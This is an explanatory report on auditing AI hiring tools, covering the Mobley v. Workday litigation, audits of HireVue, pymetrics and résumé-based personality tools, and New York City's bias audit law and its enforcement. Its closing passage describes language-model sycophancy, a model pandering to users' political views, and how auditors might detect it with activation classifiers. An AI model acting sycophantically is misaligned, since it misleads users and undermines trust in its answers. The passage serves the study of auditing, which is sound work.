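Companies have good reason to want private advice. Suppose Workday's lawyers test a tool and find an impact ratio of 0.6. If the plaintiffs could obtain that result, they would have much of the first step of their case. A cautious company might then not test at all, and nobody would find the problem. With privilege, its lawyers can find the disparity and tell the company to fix it.

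In principle, privilege also leaves the facts available and withholds only the other side's analysis. An opponent can collect the same applications and scores, hire her own statistician and choose her own comparisons. According to Favro in *AI Governance*, Judge Beeler thought the bias testing had some value as evidence but was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact. Real applicants' scores and outcomes would be better evidence.

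In *Mobley*, the same order kept the plaintiffs from getting either Workday's tests or its customers' data from the company. Each ruling is defensible by itself, since a lawyer's work deserves protection and a software company should not give away its customers' records. But the plaintiffs cannot see Workday's tests, and to get the data to run their own they would have to make separate demands on many employers. The ruling on customers' data probably harmed them more than the ruling on the tests.

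The University of Pennsylvania also argued that secrecy encourages candor, and the Supreme Court was not persuaded. Judge Beeler may still have been right, because the university wanted a new privilege, while the privilege for legal advice is very old and no court is likely to drop it for AI companies. But the case illustrates how people who want to keep an assessment secret tend to overstate how much honesty depends on secrecy. Companies also have reasons to test without secrecy, because customers ask about bias and some laws require audits.

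Another objection is that privilege rewards companies for keeping results from regulators. Workday benefited from never having given its data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, advises clients to separate testing for legal advice from testing for compliance. A company that does this could privately find a problem with a tool under one comparison and publish a different comparison that looks fine. The Uniform Guidelines guarded against such selective reporting by calling for employers to report every relationship they had investigated.

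Workday can tell customers that it tests for bias without disclosing the results. Its fact sheet is promotional material, which could not replace evidence of validity under the Guidelines. Customers should give it little weight as evidence of fairness.

The burden of proof limits how much evidence privilege conceals, because an employer that defends a test as job-related will have to reveal the validity study it relies on. The employer has no such reason to reveal an unfavorable impact ratio, so privilege conceals the most at the first step of a case, when the challenger has the least information.

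A fairer arrangement would protect the lawyers' analysis but give the other side's expert the scored applications, with group labels and without names. The expert could work under a confidentiality order like the one in *Kronos*. Courts can already order this disclosure when one party controls the data. If a vendor processes applications owned by hundreds of employers, its contracts with them would have to allow the disclosure. CDF Labor Law suggests that, before signing a vendor contract, employers negotiate clear rights to their scoring data and any bias-test results.

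The ruling is a magistrate judge's order, so it does not bind other courts. Favro contrasts it with two rulings that refused privilege for AI-related material. One concerned documents that a criminal defendant had generated with a chatbot. The other, which involved OpenAI, concerned a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs that the court treated as a business record even though lawyers appeared to have been involved. A company that tests its models as a routine part of development would have a harder time claiming privilege than Workday did.

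### The case in December 2026

The plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to overturn the order. On June 24 she left it in place, calling it "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law".

By then Mobley had three fellow plaintiffs, and the claims included sex discrimination and violations of California law. Workday had argued that the California claims were not connected closely enough to the state, but two days earlier Judge Lin had let them proceed because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues report in a second article that she also allowed a claim that the tools use proxies for illness, such as medical leave. She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants. The plaintiffs have since filed a fourth amended complaint, and Workday has denied liability.

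In September the plaintiffs were seeking class-action status, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). People don't have to opt in to a class, so the class could include far more than the about 15,000 people who have joined the age collective. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and also asked the judge to break up the collective.

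Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, and each chooses whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them. Two companies built those features and trained them on different data. Workday argues that recruiters made the decisions, and that for most of the people who opted in "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data from discovery do not include ages.

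The plaintiffs' slow start may have contributed to that serious gap, but federal record-keeping rules also made it more likely. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers were supposed to track selection by race, sex and ethnic group but not by age, so even an employer that followed them carefully might have no age data to hand over. An analyst with access to the resumes could estimate ages from graduation dates.

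Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from the nearly 500 that had not. But these reports could look much the same even if the feature disadvantaged older applicants, because most applications fail with or without it. For example, if 8% of applicants over 40 and 10% of younger ones got an interview with the feature off, and 5% and 10% did with it on, the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. The share of older applicants turned down would rise only from 92% to 95%.

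Even the rates would not be conclusive, since employers that switch the feature on may differ in size or industry from those that don't. But the rates would be much better evidence than the declarations, and calculating them requires applicant data from both groups of employers.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person who joined it will have to pursue the age claim alone and may have to ask every employer separately for the records. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put anyone at a disadvantage.

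## The first audits of hiring algorithms, 2018 to 2022

Before any court considered Workday's software, a few researchers and consultants had tried to check other companies' hiring algorithms. Some had access only to what anyone could read or buy, while others had a company's documents or code.

### How a learned model differs from a paper test

A psychologist who writes a paper test usually starts with a theory, such as that dispatchers need to keep several facts in mind, and writes questions that require this. A developer who trains a hiring model can instead use a computer to select the features that best separate good employees from everyone else. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) warns that this method may turn up relationships that no expert can explain, such as one between the cadence of a person's voice and job performance. Such a relationship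 might be real, but without a reason to expect it, nobody can be confident that it will hold for the next group of applicants.

An apparent link between a hiring test and job performance might be luck. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with 64 features that the company pymetrics used to score how people play short games. A client typically supplied data on only 50 to 100 of its best employees. If none of the 64 features were related to performance, about three would still pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

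The model also needs labels that mark who counts as a good employee. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* explains how a program might use current employees' résumés and sales figures to learn which keywords successful employees tend to use. Like a validity study of current staff, such a program has no performance data on rejected applicants. Labels can also come from past hiring decisions or managers' ratings, in which case they carry over any bias in those judgments.

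A model is also much easier to revise than a paper test. Revising a paper test means writing new questions and trying them on people, but a vendor can drop a feature, retrain the model and recalculate the impact ratio at little cost.

Amazon discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down without telling the public, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. Reuters revealed the bias in 2018. Deleting each applicant's sex would not reliably prevent this kind of bias, because if most past hires were men, words more common on men's résumés can look like signs of a good employee. Amazon had the model and the résumés it needed to find the bias, but the women who applied did not.

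### What 18 vendors claimed

In April 2019 Raghavan and colleagues studied the industry using only public information. They started with 322 companies, mostly recruiting start-ups, and narrowed them down to 18 that used predictive models to assess applicants. They then searched each company's website, including its white papers and webinars, but did not request product demonstrations.

Fifteen of the 18 companies mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance, and three of those named the four-fifths rule. The researchers recorded no validation information for 13 of the companies. Good&Co published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questions, but nothing similar for the algorithm that used the answers to recommend people for "culture fit".

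The law helps explain why vendors emphasized bias. Because the Uniform Guidelines call for validation only where there is adverse impact, a vendor that keeps impact ratios above 0.8 can spare its customers a validity study. HireVue and pymetrics both described building a model and testing it on different groups. If it had an adverse impact, they removed features closely correlated with race or sex, or gave them less weight, and tested again. Both companies said this reduced accuracy only slightly.

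Raghavan and colleagues also argued that finding a less discriminatory alternative used to be difficult because someone had to develop another test. A vendor can now easily try many versions of a model, so an employer may find it hard to legally defend using one with an avoidable adverse impact.

Frida Polli of pymetrics told Fortune (2019) that the four-fifths rule was a "minimum standard for avoiding bias" and that most common hiring practices fail it. The comparison may be fair, but the rule does not measure validity. The researchers also could not check whether the vendors' claims were true, or whether the vendors that published nothing were doing careful work in private.

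### Interviews and documents at HireVue

HireVue sells software that scores recorded interviews and games. In its complaint *In re HireVue*, the privacy group EPIC objected to the company's secret algorithms and accused it of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. HireVue then hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote a well-known book criticizing algorithms.

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of HireVue's software, a ready-made assessment for early-career candidates. The assessment scored candidates on eight competencies, such as adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked advanced to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. In April and May 2020, ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a customer, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical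 candidates. It asked them how the algorithm could fail and how that would affect them. HireVue and ORCAA then decided which concerns were most pressing and planned how to address them.

ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It did not examine the code or the training data, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021).

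The audit still found problems that impact ratios could easily have missed. HireVue was sending about 5% of videos to a human to score because they contained too little to analyze. The rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, which closed the gap in that rate. ORCAA gives no figures on whether the candidates did better or worse as a result, which probably matters more to them.

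HireVue also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment. People who quit have no score, so an analysis of scores alone leaves them out.

ORCAA considered validity only as it related to fairness. It checked whether the models predicted the scores that trained reviewers would have given or that candidates would have earned on psychometric tests. It did not check whether people with high scores did their jobs well.

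Richard Landers, an industrial psychologist, examined validity more closely in a separate audit, a summary of which was published by HireVue (2020). He took the assessments himself, collected 983 pages of documents and spent nine hours in meetings with the company. He praised its job analysis and found its claims generally justified, but his summary also describes some weak evidence. Agreement among the human reviewers ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. This is lower than usual for structured interviews, though Landers cautioned that the figures might not be comparable. Training a model on reviewers' average ratings can reduce the effect of their individual mistakes, but the model will still repeat any mistakes they share.

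HireVue also reported an average correlation of 0.47 with outcomes such as job performance and turnover, from 20 studies of about 84,000 people. The materials gave only labels for these outcomes, so Landers could not tell exactly what the employers had measured. Albemarle's study had a similar defect. For the games, many validity figures apparently came from the same people whose data HireVue had used to develop the scoring, which tends to inflate such figures.

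HireVue publicized the ORCAA audit in January 2021 and called the assessment "representative", but ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". HireVue also announced that it had dropped facial analysis. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that the company had decided to do so before the audit.

Critics accused HireVue of using the audit for publicity. Brookings suggested that under clear standards the audit might count only as a case study or a review. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which runs a certification course for auditors, told HR Brew that reports like those from HireVue and pymetrics were not audits (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

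HireVue replied that its press release had specified the scope, that ORCAA had asked to concentrate on one use, and that HireVue had not limited the auditors' access in any way. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment. In her firm's report, which is more qualified than the press release, ORCAA stated that the audit was not comprehensive and that it had accepted HireVue's assurances about which problems HireVue had fixed.

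### Code and data from pymetrics

In summer 2020 four computer scientists from Northeastern University audited pymetrics with much deeper access. The company asked a client's best employees to play 12 games and trained a model to find applicants who played similarly. Before releasing a model, pymetrics calculated impact ratios for a separate group of earlier players, typically more than 10,000, who had reported their race and sex. The auditors wanted to know whether this check worked.

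The auditors received the code for seven finished client projects and the data for one of them. They also watched an employee train and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code they had examined.

The code calculated impact ratios correctly, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then fed the software manipulated employee data, such as a dishonest client might supply, and tried to get a biased model past the check. They failed because the software either produced a model that passed or could not produce one.

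A pymetrics employee could have done it more easily, because nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from skipping the check and uploading a biased model. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also examined what happened when a player skipped part of a game. The software filled the gap with the median value for that feature, which could have distorted the impact ratios because some racial groups had more gaps than others. The auditors filled the gaps by other methods and recalculated, and the model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at the cutoffs pymetrics normally used. An outsider who saw only final scores would not have known which values were missing.

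Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, within limits the two sides had agreed in advance. The auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. The second limit matters because a model can satisfy the rule for race and sex separately but fail it for combinations of the two. Suppose each of four groups has 100 applicants, and 50 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women pass. The rates are 55% for white and 50% for Black applicants, and 55% for men and 50% for women, so both impact ratios are about 0.91. But Black women pass at two-thirds the rate of white women, which is below four-fifths.

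The auditors report that pymetrics was interested in examining such combinations but was concerned that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could lead to a legal dispute.

The auditors did not investigate whether the games measure anything that matters for a job, because they did not consider themselves qualified to judge. The company showed them its validation results in a confidential presentation, and they encouraged it to publish the results. They also did not audit the company's later checks on real applicants, who might differ from the earlier players. Although the auditors had access to the code, their audit left open whether the tool could pick good employees.

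### Changing the file instead of the person

Humantic AI and Crystal sold software that inferred an applicant's personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Neither company published its training data. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested both products from the outside. The researchers bought subscriptions for about $3,000 and recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, most of whom supplied a résumé and a LinkedIn profile. They then changed details that should not affect a personality score, such as the file format, and compared the results.

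They were testing the reliability of the scores. For a test used to make decisions about individuals, they required a correlation of at least 0.90 between the two sets of scores. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most consistent personality trait.

| What changed | Tool | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
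| Résumé with or without a LinkedIn link | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Same résumé, 31 days later | Humantic AI | 0.96 to 1.00 |

In Crystal, two people's scores for "Steadiness" roughly doubled when their résumés were PDFs instead of plain text, and two others' roughly halved.

The researchers partly explained Humantic AI's behavior by experimenting with their own accounts. If a document contained an email address and a LinkedIn link, the software permanently connected the two. A page containing only that email address then received the same personality scores as the LinkedIn profile. One student had listed a referee's email address, and the software connected it to the student's profile.

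The researchers ran the résumés with and without LinkedIn links about four months apart, so a software update or a change to someone's profile could explain part of the difference. They ran the résumés and profiles through Crystal on the same day, so such changes are less likely to have affected that comparison. All the students were in technical fields, and range restriction may have lowered the correlations.

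Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither tool was a valid way to assess personality for hiring. Unreliability does limit validity. In standard test theory, a score's correlation with job performance cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If résumés and LinkedIn profiles are treated as two forms of one test, Crystal's lowest figure gives a limit of

$$\sqrt{0.233} \approx 0.48$$

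That is above the 0.31 that Sackett's team estimated for cognitive ability tests, so the instability alone does not prove that the scores predict nothing. It does show that the two sources are not interchangeable, yet both vendors let employers compare candidates across them. If an employer scored some applicants from résumés and others from LinkedIn, their ranking would depend partly on which document was used.

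### Who paid and who could publish

| Audit | Who paid | Who set the questions | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA | HireVue | ORCAA, HireVue and the people they interviewed | HireVue released the report to readers who signed an agreement |
| Wilson and colleagues | pymetrics, through a grant to the university | Both sides agreed the scope; the auditors kept their tests secret | The auditors, except for confidential code, data and manuals |
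| Rhea and colleagues | Public and university research grants | The researchers | The researchers |

The Northeastern team took several precautions because pymetrics was paying for the audit. The university received all the money before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors could publish unfavorable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. They posted the contract and budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for a competitor. At the company's request, the public version of Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits the section on model training.

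Brookings observed that academics with other sources of income had done a more thorough company-funded audit than ORCAA, a firm that depended on such contracts. The worry about incentives is reasonable, but two cases cannot show that money caused the difference. ORCAA was also studying a different question, how the software affected people.

Many companies avoided audits. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that the company could not fix and could no longer plausibly deny knowing about. Workday later dealt with a similar risk by testing under legal privilege. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing company, said she had turned down audits when companies insisted on reviewing them before publication.

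Rhea and colleagues could run their audit without a company's permission. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate, but they declined to avoid a conflict of interest, giving up possible access to the company's data, features and model parameters. They could show that Crystal's scores changed with the file format, but not what in the model or its training caused the change. Pymetrics let the Northeastern team read its code, so the team could confirm that the company kept race and sex out of its training data and rechecked its models after adjusting them. The team could not have learned either fact by playing the games as applicants.

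## New York City's bias audit law and its results, 2021 to 2026

HireVue and pymetrics let auditors in voluntarily, and any company that feared the result could refuse. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) formally removed that choice. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for disparate impact within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The law took effect in January 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it that July, after two rounds of draft rules.

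### Which tools count

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modeling or similar techniques to give a score, classification or recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other evidence.

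Suppose an employer weights a program's score at 40%, an interview at 40% and a typing exercise at 20%. The employer needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh the interview, unless the employer also lets the score overrule other conclusions. If the employer raises the score's weight to 41% and lowers the interview's to 39%, it needs an audit, although the program affects applicants in practically the same way.

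For the law to apply, a computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs and their weights. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) points out that this excludes a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate. The law also does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It therefore probably does not cover a tool like HiredScore's Fetch, which suggests people for open positions.

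The employer decides whether its own use of a tool fits the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and found that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted the test to stay, and the city kept it.

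### What the auditor calculates

An auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it has been done.

For a tool that makes yes-or-no decisions, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The pymetrics auditors had agreed not to examine those combinations. In the city's worked example, a résumé screener selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.98. The lowest ratio is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the tool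 selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Because small groups give erratic results, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate.

Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these the auditor finds the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample, and calculates

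$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group scoring above the median}}{\text{share of the highest-scoring group above the median}}$$

In the city's second example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median for "culture fit", so the ratio for women is 0.82.

The median may be far from the score an applicant needs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment, and 50 of each group score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, but the required audit would not show this.

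The law's list of groups comes from the federal EEO-1 reports. It does not include age or disability, so an audit under this law would provide no evidence on Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. Now that the EEOC has voted to end those reports, the city may have to write its own list.

### What the law leaves out

The employer must post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

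The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer may post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it could still be liable under federal, state or city discrimination law.

The law does not require evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance, or require the auditor to inspect the input features, training data or model. The auditor needs only a spreadsheet with each applicant's group and result to do the required calculations. This is less than black-box access, because she never has to run the tool.

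The council left room for broader audits. The law defines a bias audit as including, but not limited to, a test of disparate impact, and the city treats the calculations it requires as a minimum. Groves and colleagues found that some published audits went well beyond that minimum.

Such a narrow audit is defensible because it is cheap, does not require vendors to reveal trade secrets, and can use selection rates to show whether a tool favors one group. But the results are only as reliable as the applicant data, and the city's rules on data are loose.

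### How pooling can hide a disparity

An auditor should normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool, and may combine records from several employers. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before.

Suppose two employers use the same program.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
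|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.33 |
| Together | 80 of 200 (40%) | 95 of 250 (38%) | 0.95 |

At Employer A, women have a much lower chance of being selected than men. At Employer B, men have the lower chance, and their ratio is 0.75 because the city's method divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Both disparities nearly disappear in the pooled data because four-fifths of the women applied to B, which selected women at a higher rate. Both employers could post the pooled ratio of 0.95, and a woman applying to A would have no way of knowing that it did not describe her chances.

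Pooling employers' data has a legitimate purpose, because a small employer has too few applicants for a useful audit. But the Uniform Guidelines let an employer borrow another's validity study only if the jobs are similar, and New York's rules set no such condition for pooling. An auditor can therefore combine a bank's records on software engineers with an airline's on baggage handlers. The auditor could prevent the problem by publishing each employer's rates next to the pooled ones, without naming the other employers.

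In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, and found signs of pooling. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to share some underlying results. The rules allow this, but readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it had posted.

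### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit report. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of hourly workers.

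The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no report may use no automated tool, or use one it considers exempt. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere the students did not look. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept it private, which would be a violation if it used the tool. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. The researchers call this "null compliance", because nobody can calculate a violation rate without knowing which employers the law covers.

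They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which allowed it to comply with the law without an audit.

An employer with a bad audit result has a strong incentive not to post it. The law's maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that draws on a posted ratio can cost much more. Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A New York employer could often keep its results private by not posting them, much as Workday could keep its bias tests private by claiming legal privilege.

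In the later, wider search, Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits, locating them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, but the law does not cover all such software, so a company with no located audit was not necessarily violating it. The researchers found 2024 counterparts for only 13 of the 25 reports they located from 2023, even though an employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year.

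### Missing and invented data

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The interviewees said the arithmetic was easy but the data was hard to get. The law makes employers responsible for complying, but vendors often hold the records. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party" and had to press it aggressively for data. Others encountered non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors.

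Auditors also had great freedom to choose what to analyze. One said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The city lets employers limit the data to a region or a period, though the audit should include the reason.

Many employers did not know the race or sex of all their applicants. City rules forbid auditors to guess either one, but the interviewees reported that some inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is about half male. Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common such practices were, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. But auditors had little reason to make up accounts that reflect badly on their own industry.

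The published reports point to the same problem. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. They worked out how much difference this could make. If a tool selected $s$ of a group's $n$ known applicants, and $x$ other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

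$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The city's résumé example includes 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. In the example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and the ratio of their selection rate to that of white applicants was 0.84. If all 250 unknown applicants were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the tool rejected all of them, to 1.27, if it selected all of them.

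The researchers acknowledge that neither extreme is likely. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones.

An auditor could narrow the range by also publishing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected. If it selected 120 of the 250, the ratio for Black applicants would have to be between 0.63 and 1.10. The city does not require auditors to publish this number, although they would already have it.

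If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The city has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any standard for test data. About 16% of the reports used test data. At least one audit assigned fake applicants scores from a random number generator. Those scores could differ between groups only by chance, so the audit contained no information about the tool. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

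### How many tools had a disparity

Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the reports they found, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected more audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Part of the difference comes from counting audits rather than ratios. A single audit may contain 20 or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread over many audits.

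Some of those low ratios are probably due to chance. The city's format has 14 combinations of race and sex, and the auditor compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and each group has 20 applicants. The group with the most selections would typically have about 14 and the one with the fewest about 6, a ratio of about 0.4. One auditor complained to Groves and colleagues that choosing the comparison group after seeing the results undermines the statistics.

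The low ratios partly fit this explanation. All of them came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing men with women, where the groups are usually large. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of nonwhite applicants had less than four-fifths the rate of a white group, which deserves investigation. The other 59% showed no clear trend in which group had the low rate.

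Published audits probably make tools look better than they are. One employer took down a report that had ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Some auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. They had not measured this, but they had seen audits that their clients never posted.

Vendors and auditors still drew confident conclusions. In one audit based entirely on test data, every result was marked green. Another auditor said tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

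### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective." The city had reviewed 32 companies that had posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential violations involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

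Nobody had fully investigated these possible breaches, and one company may account for several. Still, the city's reviewers missed most of what the Comptroller's staff noticed in the same documents, which shows that access to evidence is of little use to people who do not know what to look for. The city's reviewers had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

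All 32 companies had posted something, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations are likely to be. The city depended on complaints to find those employers, but an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that a program scored her. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline for complaints, 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

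The city answered that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting conducts bias audits under the law, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. The city promised to track complaints and consult technical experts. It also promised to use interviews, tool demonstrations and system documentation in its investigations, which would give it some of the outside-the-box information that the law does not require auditors to see.

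The city declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter most because they leave employers that disclose nothing unexamined. The city's claim that violations are not widespread is weak because it had hardly looked for them.

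The department has since become more active. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over as commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani increased its budget and staff. Algorithmic decision-making is one of Levine's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), which advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff would help the department handle the complaints and reviews, but the law's definition of a covered tool would still leave employers to make most of the judgments about whether their tools are covered.

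### What other laws ask for

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell people when they use it for employment decisions. The Act does not require an audit, so a rejected applicant still has to find evidence of a discriminatory effect herself.

California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect on October 1, 2025. They do not require a bias test, but an employer's testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which would help a plaintiff such as Mobley who needs old applicant records. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) described the state's rules for employers as increasingly complex.

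Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, required more than New York City's. Employers would have to assess the risk of discrimination from their tools every year, and developers would have to give them summaries of the training data and of how they had evaluated the system. Lawmakers tried repeatedly to narrow the law before it took effect, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026.

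The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Its requirements for this software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest. Developers would have to document a tool's design, training data and test results, and build it to log its use. They could generally certify their own hiring tools without an outside auditor. But regulators could demand the documentation and training data, and ask for the source code if those were not enough to judge whether the tool complied.

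## What deeper access adds to an audit, 2024 to 2026

New York City's bias audits require only a spreadsheet of results. In 2024, two groups of researchers disagreed about how much an auditor gains by seeing more than a system's answers. Other researchers have since begun to measure that gain.

### The case against relying on queries

According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with black-box access can show that a model has a flaw but not that it has none. One dangerous answer proves that the model can give such answers, but even after a thousand harmless ones, the auditor can draw conclusions about the questions she didn't ask only by assuming that the model would have answered them harmlessly too.

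One example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' views. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, she can only compare its answers to each group. With access to the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes, she can train a classifier to predict from them which kind of user is writing. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't encode that information and so can't be acting on it. This is stronger evidence than balanced answers, although a better classifier might have succeeded.

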